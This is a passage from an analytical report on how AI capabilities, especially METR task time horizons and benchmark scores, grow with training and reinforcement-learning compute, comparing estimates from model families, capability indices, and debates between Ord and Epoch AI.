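The average gain is 1.2 standard deviations. Greenblatt thinks GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times as much effective compute, which gives 0.8 to 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. He found a similar return among OpenAI's reasoning models. Scores on Codeforces programming contests and on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose by about one standard deviation from o1-preview to o1, and again from o1 to o3. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, but Greenblatt guessed the ratio for the earlier pair. For these models, he counts compute for reinforcement learning, not total training compute.

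Comparing human brain sizes gives a higher return. People whose brains are one standard deviation larger, or about 12 percent by volume, score about 0.3 standard deviations higher on IQ tests. A tenfold increase in size is about 20 such steps, which would add 6 standard deviations. If a model needs a hundred times the compute to become ten times larger, because its training data also grows, the return falls to 3 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute. Greenblatt gives this comparison little weight, partly because the same genes or effects of ageing could influence both brain size and intelligence.

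The other comparison uses AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, it went from about the level of the 1,000th best human player to somewhat above the best. Greenblatt puts this gain at 1.9 standard deviations for slightly less than three times the compute, or around 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase. He notes that comparing two points in one run can exaggerate the return, because the learning rate falls during training and the model may be the wrong size for the shorter run. He also recalls that progress through the human range was slower than this figure implies.

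These higher figures raise his estimate slightly, from about 1 to 1.2, but he calls the error bars huge. He mixes standard deviations within a profession with those of broader groups such as SAT takers, and a standard deviation among professionals could represent a very different amount of skill than one in a broader group. He suspects that the method overstates progress near the top of the human range. He also considers an alternative, a 20-fold improvement in rank for each tenfold increase in compute, such as moving from 2,000th best to 100th. That might work better near the top, but he thinks it would understate progress beyond human level.

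The ECI offers a partial check on the exam comparison. In Epoch AI's table, the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 113.0 and the original GPT-4 scores 126.2. With Greenblatt's range for effective compute, this 13.2-point difference equals 2.7 to 4.0 points per doubling, which is consistent with most of the estimates from model families.

However, standard deviations don't convert to ECI points at a fixed rate. The average exam gain of 1.2 standard deviations corresponds to 13.2 ECI points, or 11 points per standard deviation. A gain of about one standard deviation in programming and mathematics corresponds to 6.9 points between o1-preview and o1, but only 4.4 between o1 and o3. A forecaster who multiplied Greenblatt's 1.2 standard deviations by a single conversion factor could get an ECI return off by a factor of two or more.

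## How much longer do the tasks an AI can finish become with each doubling?

Each doubling of training compute makes the tasks an AI can finish about 1.4 times as long, according to the family study by Whitfill and colleagues. A separate estimate from benchmark scores gives about 1.5 times. Both figures come from a few open-weight models that can finish tasks that take people a few minutes at most, while the best AIs now finish tasks that take days.

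### How METR fits a time horizon

METR's tasks take humans from a few seconds to about 30 hours. METR researcher David Rein gives some examples in an interview with the podcast AXRP, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. One of the shortest tasks is to pick which of a few files probably contains a password. A task of several minutes might be to write a short script that processes a table of 50 or 100 rows. One of the eight-hour tasks is to repair a neural network after someone has scrambled its embeddings, the numbers it uses to represent tokens.

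METR measures how long a task takes humans by taking the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so one very slow person doesn't dominate the result. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that there are typically about four attempts per task. For 29 percent of tasks, METR has no usable timings and relies on an expert's estimate.

METR then runs each AI six times on every task, checks the runs for cheating, and fits a logistic curve:

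log-odds of success = α − β × log₂(t)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, α measures the strength of the AI, and β is the log-odds lost each time the task doubles in length. At a success rate of 50 percent the log-odds are zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β).

METR's main method fits a separate β for each AI, but a single β for all of them predicts results on held-out tasks better, as Nguyen and Fithian confirmed. With a shared β, doubling compute multiplies the horizon by 2^(a/β), where a is the resulting increase in α. The elasticity of the horizon is therefore a/β. For example, if doubling a task's length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.6 (β) and doubling compute raises them by 0.27 (a), the elasticity is 0.45. It is the same at a success rate of 80 percent, because the 80 percent horizon is the same fraction of the 50 percent horizon for every AI.

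### The latest measurements

The table shows how far the horizon has risen since GPT-4. The first four rows come from METR's January 2026 task suite. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and the one for GPT-6 Astra comes from Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which cites The Information.

| AI | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
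|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | about a work week | not reported |

The intervals widen towards the bottom because the January suite had few tasks that the newest AIs couldn't do. By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It published an update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

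Faisal reports a current doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 3.3 doublings a year. On the January suite, METR found a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024 and 131 days for models released since 2023.

### What model families show

These trends reflect both more compute and better methods. Whitfill and colleagues isolate the effect of compute in their study of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They find an elasticity of 0.454, which means that each doubling of compute multiplies the horizon by 1.37.

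Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of the study's 30 horizons from scores on benchmarks other than METR's, such as the science questions of GPQA. They ran METR's own tasks only on the Llama models, and less carefully than METR usually does. When only an average score is available, converting it to a horizon requires assuming how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, which is β in the formula above. If the assumed β is 20 percent too low, the elasticity comes out 25 percent too high.

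The 30 points also contain less information than 30 independent points would, because they come from testing the same few models on several benchmarks. The close fit shows only that one slope describes these two families well over about four orders of magnitude of compute.

#### Which doublings the elasticity counts

The 0.454 figure comes from the fit that uses each model's compute-optimal equivalent instead of its raw compute. The size of a doubling on this adjusted scale depends on which version of the Chinchilla law is used to convert the compute. Whitfill and colleagues cite the 2022 paper for the formula. The table converts the compute of the Llama 3.1 models, each trained on about 15 trillion tokens, using both the 2022 paper's published values and the 2024 refit.

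| Step | Doublings of raw compute | Adjusted doublings, 2022 values | Adjusted doublings, 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B to 70B | 3.1 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| 70B to 405B | 2.5 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Whole family | 5.7 | 6.5 | 8.0 |

The measured horizons are the same in every column, so more doublings mean a smaller gain from each. If the number of doublings for the rest of the sample changes in the same proportion as for Llama 3.1, the elasticity of 0.454 based on the 2022 values becomes about 0.52 per doubling of raw compute and about 0.37 per adjusted doubling under the refit. At those elasticities, the horizon grows by a factor of 1.43 per raw doubling and 1.29 per adjusted doubling.

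Raw and adjusted doublings are the same for a developer who keeps the ratio of data to parameters constant, so a forecaster should use an adjusted figure. The refit of the law is more credible than the original, so the true elasticity may be a little below 0.454.

### A cross-check through the capabilities index

The capability index of Ho and colleagues gives a second way to relate the time horizon to compute. They estimate the horizon in minutes as exp(3.69 × C − 4.58), where C is a model's capability. Within a model family, they model capability as C = k × ln(F) + b, where F is training compute. Substituting this into the first formula makes the horizon proportional to F^(3.69 × k), so its elasticity with respect to compute is 3.69 × k.

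| Family | k | Elasticity | Multiple per doubling | Multiple per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 1.67 | 5.5 |
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.66 | 1.58 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 1.36 | 2.8 |
| Average | 0.168 | 0.62 | 1.54 | 4.2 |

The average is well above 0.454, mostly because of the two older families. Llama 3.1, the only family in both studies, gives 0.44. The units also differ, because Ho and colleagues used raw compute. In raw doublings, the index gives 0.62 and the family study gives roughly 0.52, a difference well within the spread between families.

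The conversion from index to horizon adds its own error. Ho and colleagues fitted it to about 60 percent of the models in METR's data and checked it on the others, with an R² of 0.85. The table compares the predicted horizons with METR's measurements, in minutes.

| AI | Predicted from the index | METR's 2025 suite | METR's January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.8 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
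| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37 | 56 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 43 | 86 | 101 |
| o3 | 108 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 181 | 138 | 214 |

The formula gives Claude Opus 4 at most half its measured horizon, perhaps because Anthropic concentrates on coding, which dominates METR's tasks but not the index. The change of task suite matters more for the elasticity. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the index rose by 1.05, while the horizon rose 26-fold on the 2025 suite and 61-fold on the newer one. A line through those two models has a slope of 3.1 on the old suite and 3.9 on the new one. With k at 0.168, the elasticity would be 0.52 on the old suite and 0.66 on the new one.

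The index route may also overstate the return. METR's data consist mainly of leading models from successive years, and developers increasingly trained the later ones to work as agents. Some of the rise in horizon per index point therefore probably comes from this change in training, and making a Llama model larger with the same recipe wouldn't produce that part of the gain.

With the inputs assumed earlier, both elasticities give slower growth than the current trend. Even at 0.62, the horizon would double only 2.4 times a year if effective compute doubled 3.8 times a year, while Faisal reports 3.3 doublings. Either effective compute is growing faster than assumed, or newer training methods lengthen the horizon more than these older families would suggest.

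### The estimate of five times per tenfold increase

The forum post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* gives a higher figure, which is easy to mistake for the return to compute. It plots METR's horizons against Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and gets a slope of 0.694, which means the horizon grows fivefold when compute grows tenfold. With only the four GPT models that had data, the slope is 0.509, and the horizon grows 3.2 times.

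The post doesn't separate the effect of compute from that of algorithms, as its author acknowledges. Qwen2 72B used about as much training compute as GPT-3.5 but has a much longer horizon, so something besides compute must have improved.

For a rough correction, we can assume that compute quadrupled each year (2 doublings) while algorithms became three times as efficient (about 1.6 doublings). The slope against compute alone would then be 1.8 times the true elasticity. Dividing by 1.8 reduces 0.694 to 0.39 and 0.509 to 0.28, both below the estimate from model families.

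Those corrected figures are probably too low. The fit was loose (R² of 0.73), and errors in the compute estimates flatten a fitted line. Epoch AI had no compute estimates for o1, o3 and several other recent models, which had some of the longest horizons. A commenter noted that DeepSeek's R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both trained with reinforcement learning, lie above a line drawn through the GPT models.

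### Why the horizon might follow a power law

Whitfill and colleagues argue from the steadiness of past trends that the elasticity is constant, which implies a power law. If the horizon, compute and algorithmic efficiency all grow at constant rates, the elasticity is a ratio of constants and so is constant too. The argument was stronger when METR's data showed a single doubling time of seven months. The horizon has grown faster since 2023, so either growth in compute or algorithmic efficiency has also sped up, or the elasticity has changed.

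A simple model of how AIs fail gives a separate reason. Suppose a task is a chain of n steps, the AI fails each step with probability p, and one failure ruins the task. The chance of success is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 50 percent gives, for small p,

n ≈ 0.69 / p

An AI that fails 1 percent of steps can manage about 69 steps, and one that fails 0.1 percent can manage about 690. If the failure rate per step, p, falls in proportion to C^−γ as compute C rises, the number of steps the AI can manage grows in proportion to C^γ. The elasticity of the horizon then equals γ, as long as longer tasks have more steps of the same kind. This matches the intuition behind METR's measure. Rein told AXRP that task length may capture something like the number of actions a task requires.

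An elasticity of 0.454 would require the error per step to fall by 27 percent with each doubling of compute. Reducible loss falls by only about 12 percent under the refitted Chinchilla law, so the step error would have to shrink roughly as the 2.5th power of reducible loss. The step error would also have to keep falling towards zero. If the AI still failed 0.1 percent of steps at any scale, no amount of compute would let it finish tasks much longer than 690 steps, and the elasticity would fall towards zero as task length approached that limit.

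#### Constant hazard

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed the continuous version of this model, in which an AI has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work. Its chance of success then falls exponentially as tasks get longer, with the time horizon as the half-life. An AI with a two-hour horizon should succeed on 25 percent of four-hour tasks and 6 percent of eight-hour tasks, and its 80 percent horizon should be about 39 minutes. Ord found that this one-parameter curve fits METR's data reasonably well.

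Repeated runs on the same task tend to have the same result, which contradicts the simplest reading of the model, in which each run fails independently at a constant rate. METR looked at how GPT-5, whose horizon was then estimated at 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them and failed every time on another third. Under the simplest reading, six successes in six runs should happen on at most 7 percent of such tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all the AIs in the data. For 83 percent of the pairings of an AI with a task, every run had the same result, compared with about 60 percent if the runs were independent.

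The failures therefore depend largely on the task. p is better read as the share of possible steps that an AI can't do at all. A longer task samples more of the possible steps, so it is more likely to include one the AI can't do. The average success rate over many tasks is still (1 − p)^n, so the power law still holds, but on this reading p falls because the AI learns new kinds of steps, not because it becomes more careful.

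#### Errors that build up

The chain model also assumes that the error rate stays the same throughout a task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) tested this by giving models the plan and all the knowledge they needed, so they only had to carry out the steps. Larger models completed many more steps correctly, even when smaller ones were almost perfect on a single step. This supports the idea that small gains in step accuracy greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can finish.

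But accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes once their own earlier mistakes were in the context. Larger models had this problem too, while models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it.

The chance of success on a task of length n can be written as exp(−h × n^q), where h sets the overall error rate and q describes how that rate changes along the task. The rate is constant when q = 1 and rises when q is above 1. The feasible length, at which the chance of success is 50%, is (0.69 / h)^(1/q), so if h falls with effective compute C as C^−γ, the elasticity becomes γ/q.

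| q | How the error rate changes during a task | Elasticity if γ = 0.454 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | Falls | 0.61 |
| 1 | Stays constant | 0.45 |
| 1.25 | Rises | 0.36 |

The horizon is still a power law in compute as long as q stays fixed. A training method that stops errors from building up would lower q and increase the gain from every later doubling. An elasticity measured on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, which don't reason at length before answering, could therefore be too low for newer models.

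### Measurement errors that change the slope

An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the elasticity. If all of METR's human times were twice as long as they should be, every horizon would be too, but the ratio between any two AIs' horizons would stay the same. Only errors that differ between models or between short and long tasks affect the elasticity.

The random error in a single model's time horizon is large. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon. According to a later list of the measure's limitations, written for METR by one of the paper's main authors, the error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, though somewhat smaller for comparisons between AIs. Across the Llama 3.1 family, a twofold error in the horizon of the smallest or largest model would change the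 slope of a line drawn between them by about 0.15, a third of the estimated elasticity. The other benchmarks in the family study reduce this error only to the extent that their own conversions are sound.

#### Few long tasks

The January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had human timings for only 5 of them. Suppose the estimates for the others are too short, and tasks listed at 8 hours really take 12, while shorter tasks are correct. An AI that moved from a 5-minute horizon to an apparent 8 hours would really have reached 12, which raises the growth in log horizon by 9 percent. For an AI that started at 2 hours, the correction is 29 percent. A slope estimated over a wide range of task lengths is therefore fairly safe from this error, but one based only on recent frontier models is not. METR's list makes a similar point, that errors in the long tasks could distort how much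 progress appeared to accelerate in 2025.

An independent reanalysis suggests that most such errors have little effect on the long-run trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Counting failed human attempts lengthened the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people changed them by a factor of 2.3.

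ErnestScribbler couldn't test one bias that might alter the doubling time. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, it would underestimate how long those tasks take and how fast horizons grow. Counting only successful attempts could have a similar effect. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, pointed out that people who can solve a simple differential equation may do so as quickly as people who can multiply two-digit numbers do the multiplication, even though the equation is obviously harder.

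#### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that each doubling in task length adds the same difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AIs by replacing the straight line with a flexible curve f that can only rise:

log-odds of success = α − β × f(log₂ t)

They found that f is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Tasks in that range are about equally hard for AIs, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their two models scored better on average than the straight line on all 12 measures of how well each predicted tasks left out of the fit. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

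With this curve, the elasticity becomes a/β divided by the slope of f. Where f is nearly flat, a small gain in ability lengthens the horizon a lot, so the elasticity can't be constant even if each doubling of compute adds the same amount to α.

The larger Llama 3.1 models probably fall in this stretch. The formula of Ho and colleagues converts the models' ECI scores to horizons of roughly 50 seconds for the 8B model, 4 minutes for the 70B and 7 minutes for the 405B. A horizon measured with the flexible curve might rise faster with compute over that range than above 30 minutes, where all the leading AIs now are.

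METR's published horizons are less affected than this suggests. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the ability scores α from their more detailed model and found that they matched METR's horizons almost exactly, with an R² of 0.996. Because of the straight line, METR's estimates follow ability across the whole set of tasks, even where ability and human time diverge. An elasticity based on METR's horizons is best read as the gain in general ability on these tasks, expressed in units of time. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the straight line may not continue for tasks longer than a day, so the next doubling of the horizon might be much easier or harder than the last.

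#### Other kinds of work

The elasticity describes software tasks that a program can score. According to METR's list, horizons are similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use. METR also mentions a set of freelance programming jobs on which OpenAI found no relation between a job's price and a model's success rate, even though price should roughly reflect hours of work. If success is unrelated to human time, β is close to zero and the elasticity a/β is meaningless.

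METR found similar exponential trends in several other domains, which suggests that the domains differ mostly in level. But in the November update, its staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. Such work is harder to improve through reinforcement learning because no program can check it.

AI companies' internal figures also suggest that horizons grow more slowly on real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons inferred from the ECI with those that OpenAI and Google reported for their own research tasks. At a success rate of 80 percent, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would leave the elasticity unchanged, but Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's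 trend predict. If that continues, each doubling of effective compute will lengthen the research tasks an AI can finish by less than METR's suite would suggest.

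## Which compute should be counted?

Forecasters should count the same compute when they estimate the return and when they project growth. For most forecasts, that means all the compute in the final training run, including pretraining and the reinforcement learning that follows. The estimates from the Llama and Qwen families count only pretraining. This made little difference because, when those models were trained, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for everything after it. Reinforcement learning now takes a much larger share of training compute.

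### One model, several returns

Suppose a developer replaces an old model with a new one that scores 12 points higher on some index. The old model had only pretraining. The new one had twice as much pretraining, an equal amount of reinforcement learning, and synthetic training text written by a larger teacher model. Each row of the table adds one item to the compute count, in arbitrary units.

The new model also writes 16 times as many tokens per answer. If it has to stop at the old model's answer length, it gains only 6 points, and the last column uses this smaller gain.

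| Compute counted | Old model | New model | Doublings | Points per doubling | Points per doubling at equal answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 10 | 20 | 1 | 12 | 6 |
| Plus reinforcement learning | 10 | 40 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Plus the teacher model and its synthetic text | 10 | 80 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Plus experiments | 100 | 400 | 2 | 6 | 3 |

The return ranges from 2 to 12 points for the same pair of models. It rises again in the last row because compute for experiments grew less than fourfold, from 90 to 320 units, while the rest grew eightfold. Counting an item that grows at the same rate as everything else doesn't change the return, however large the item is.

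Taking the rate from one row and the compute from another causes errors. A forecaster who applies the first row's 12 points per doubling to a total compute budget that doubles twice would predict a gain of 24 points, but the developer in the example gained only 12 points from that increase.

#### Experiments

Companies spend most of their research and development compute budget on experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final runs of released models took 9.6 percent of this spending at OpenAI in 2024. They put the share at 22.6 percent for MiniMax and 12.3 percent for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. Experiments keep chips less busy than a final run does, so the final run's share of the actual arithmetic is probably higher than its share of spending.

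Experiments improve capability by leading to better methods. The formula Y = F(A × C) already includes that effect in A, the efficiency multiplier, so a forecaster who adds experiment compute to C and also multiplies by algorithmic progress counts it twice. It is cleaner to leave experiment compute out of C and treat it as a cause of algorithmic progress, as Whitfill and colleagues do.

#### Teacher models

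A teacher's compute can go into either A or C, but not both. Researchers usually leave it out of C, so it ends up in A. In the example, suppose the true return is 4 points per doubling. A researcher who leaves out the teacher's compute counts two doublings, credits them with 8 points, and attributes the other 4 points to algorithms that became twice as efficient.

Anson Ho of Epoch AI points out that distillation lets a developer match an existing model with less compute, but doesn't let a developer whose largest run is 10²⁵ FLOP exceed the capabilities that run achieved. Forecasters therefore can't apply efficiency gains from distillation to frontier models as they would an ordinary algorithmic improvement.

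### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the best-known case in which the measured return depends on which compute is counted. OpenAI had raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor. GPT-5 still did better on many tasks, including coding and search, so the return between these two models is negative if only the final training run is counted.

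Epoch AI attributes this to OpenAI moving its effort to post-training. From about September 2024, developers had methods for training models to reason at length, and tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods gave the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, a developer who would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could cut pretraining to $20 million and keep post-training at $2 million.

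This doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the compute for experiments and the post-training data. Reinforcement learning requires running the model many times, which costs more with a larger model. Anthropic's models were also ahead in coding. Josh You, an Epoch AI analyst quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and regarded this as a disaster.

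The total compute used to develop GPT-5 was probably higher than for GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, or 0.85 of a doubling. Epoch AI also asks whether the count for a small model should include the compute used to train a larger model that wrote some of its training data. If GPT-5 was trained on GPT-4.5's output, a count that included GPT-4.5's compute would necessarily be higher for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5.

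In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models, including GPT-5, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. The compute of the largest training runs was growing fivefold a year, which would have multiplied it by 56 over the same period, but the largest models weren't always the best. A forecaster who projected the best models' compute from the fivefold trend would have counted 5.8 doublings in that time instead of at most 1.6.

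Epoch AI expected the shift to be temporary. Post-training compute had been growing by as much as tenfold every four months, and once it makes up a large part of the budget, tripling it nearly triples the whole budget. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5.

### How reinforcement learning scales

Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) was the first large systematic study of how scores rise with the compute used for this training. It used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, and most of its experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems.

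They fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of held-out problems that the model solved:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning alone. R₀ is the starting score, and A is now the ceiling that the score approaches, not the efficiency multiplier. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. For their best recipe, called ScaleRL, B was about 2 and the ceiling was 61 percent. With B = 2, the formula gives these returns:

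| Compute relative to C_mid | Share of possible gain reached | Added by the next doubling |
|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 6% | 14 points |
| ½ | 20% | 30 points |
| 1 | 50% | 30 points |
| 2 | 80% | 14 points |
| 4 | 94% | 4 points |

The same recipe can therefore look very productive or nearly exhausted, depending on when the researcher measures it.

Khatri and colleagues tested the curve by fitting it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and extending it to 100,000. The model's score closely followed the prediction. From three repeated runs of the recipe, they estimated the error in the ceiling at about 0.02, or 2 percentage points. The test covers only one doubling, though, while Marin's forecast of pretraining loss covered about eight.

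The ceiling depends on the training recipe and the model. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52 to 61 percent in one comparison. Letting the model write longer answers slowed learning at first but also raised the ceiling. A larger model beat the 8-billion-parameter model's final score with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. The gain from a given amount of reinforcement-learning compute thus depends on the pretrained model, and a single total of training compute doesn't reflect this.

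Some researchers use a simpler law with no plateau, in which each doubling adds the same number of points. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that the plateau usually appears only late in training, beyond what most researchers can afford. Both laws fit its data almost perfectly. Their extrapolations were reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics, but less so in coding and planning. Such data can't show which law will hold over the many more doublings that a long forecast needs.

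#### From reinforcement learning to total compute

These curves show the return on reinforcement-learning compute, while most forecasts project total training compute. Converting between the two depends on reinforcement learning's current share of the total. According to Khatri and colleagues, DeepSeek used 3.75 percent as much compute for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning as for its pretraining. Doubling the reinforcement-learning compute would raise the total by only 3.6 percent, or about a twentieth of a doubling.

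| Reinforcement learning relative to pretraining | Rise in the total when it doubles | Doublings of the total | Return on total compute, as a multiple of the return on reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.014 | 70 |
| 3.75% | 3.6% | 0.051 | 20 |
| 10% | 9% | 0.13 | 8 |
| 100% | 50% | 0.58 | 1.7 |
| 1,000% | 91% | 0.93 | 1.1 |

Suppose each doubling of reinforcement learning compute always adds 2 points to an index. If reinforcement learning's share of total compute is the same as DeepSeek's, the measured gain is 39 points per doubling of total compute. When reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, the measured gain is 3.4 points. It falls by more than 90 percent even though reinforcement learning works as well as before.

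#### Ord's argument

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord argues that this period of gains from little compute is nearly over and that reinforcement learning scales poorly. He compares two charts of scores on the mathematics competition AIME, which OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Letting the model use 100 times as much compute to answer raised its score from about 20 to 80 percent, or about 9 percentage points per doubling. Giving it 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised its score from about 33 to 66 percent, or about 5 points per doubling.

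At that slope, going from 20 to 80 percent through reinforcement learning alone would take 10,000 times the compute. OpenAI's chart for o3, the next major reasoning model, is consistent with this, showing a rise from 26 to 88 percent over the same increase in compute.

Ord then compares reinforcement learning with pretraining. Earlier estimates suggest that increasing answer-time computation about 1,000-fold improves a model as much as increasing pretraining 100-fold. Reinforcement learning must increase by the square of the answer-time increase to have the same effect, so matching 100 times the pretraining would take a million times the reinforcement learning. One doubling of pretraining would then be equivalent to three doublings of reinforcement learning. Ord finds this plausible because reinforcement learning gives the model less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation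 as predicting text does.

Developers still benefited from scaling reinforcement learning because they started with so little of it. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raises total training compute by only 9 percent if it starts at 1 percent of pretraining compute, but 5.5-fold if it starts equal to pretraining compute. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, an online discussion from February 2026, Ord estimated that developers could still increase reinforcement learning compute about tenfold before it matched pretraining, and could afford another tenfold increase after that.

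#### The reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that Ord's data are limited. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts, and the slopes are estimated from few points. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small share of the cost, so later methods have probably improved the slope. Epoch AI cites Khatri and colleagues, who found that ScaleRL's slope was more than twice an older method's, though at much smaller scale than o1 or o3.

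If the slope on a logarithmic compute axis doubles, an improvement that took 10,000 times as much compute would take only 100 times as much. Ord's estimate of the increase needed to match a 100-fold increase in pretraining would fall from a millionfold to a thousandfold.

Ord's ratio of three to one also conflicts with Epoch AI's earlier view that tripling post-training was at least as useful as tripling pretraining. Neither figure rests on much evidence, since Ord relies mainly on one competition and Epoch AI calls its own estimate rough. But Epoch AI agrees with Ord that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models make good use of longer answers. Both also accept that the early gains were large and took little training compute, and they disagree mostly about how much compute further gains will require.

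### What the first reasoning models gained

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg measured those early gains by estimating how much more pretraining compute a model without reasoning training would have needed to match a reasoning model. They fitted an S-curve from pretraining compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's GPT models, found the compute at which the curve reached the reasoning model's score, and divided it by the compute of the model without reasoning training.

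On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, o1's improvement over GPT-4o, its likely starting point, was equivalent to about a ninefold increase in pretraining compute. Across three science and mathematics benchmarks, and including Anthropic's Claude models, the equivalent increase was roughly tenfold, or 3.3 doublings, within a range of 1 to 100. Ho and Berg think the reasoning models probably took less than 20 percent more training compute, which is at most about a quarter of a doubling. Counting only that increase would make the return per doubling more than 12 times the return to pretraining.

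On a logarithmic scale, about half of the gain came from reasoning training and half from longer thinking when answering, with each half worth about 3×. Ho and Berg based this split on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended reasoning. They assumed that it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, and compared the two with extended reasoning switched off. Even then, the newer model wrote two to three times as many tokens, so some of the gain credited to training came from longer answers. Extended reasoning multiplied the newer model's output by a further 10 to 20.

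Like Ho's estimate from gpt-oss-20b, the tenfold figure could be too low because the curve fitted across GPT models includes gains from better methods. The gain also varied by task. With its longest reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much in compute terms on a mathematics test as on GPQA Diamond. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement, and creative writing barely benefited. They suspect that reasoning helps most where a program can check the answer, and such tasks are common in benchmarks. A tenfold gain on those tasks therefore doesn't imply a tenfold gain in general ability. However, Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* describes a faster rise in the ECI since 2024, which roughly coincides with the spread of reasoning models.

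### Computation at answer time

A developer pays for training once but for answer-time computation with every use, so a forecaster can't simply add the two together. The forecaster can instead compare models at the same answer-time budget, or estimate the return on answer-time computation separately. *Metrics of model ability* (2026) describes two common patterns for that return. In one, each doubling of spending raises the score by a fixed number of points, and in the other it multiplies the score by a fixed factor. The paper also says that some tasks may follow neither pattern.

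Equal budgets are a poor basis for comparing time horizons, because longer tasks need more work. In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt proposes measuring an AI's cost as a fraction of what a person would cost for the same task. If an AI moves from one-hour to four-hour tasks and uses four times as much computation per task, that fraction stays the same. Developers could repeat such a gain without making AI labour more expensive than human labour. If the AI needs 16 times as much, the fraction quadruples, and part of the gain came from spending more on the AI for each hour the task would take a person.

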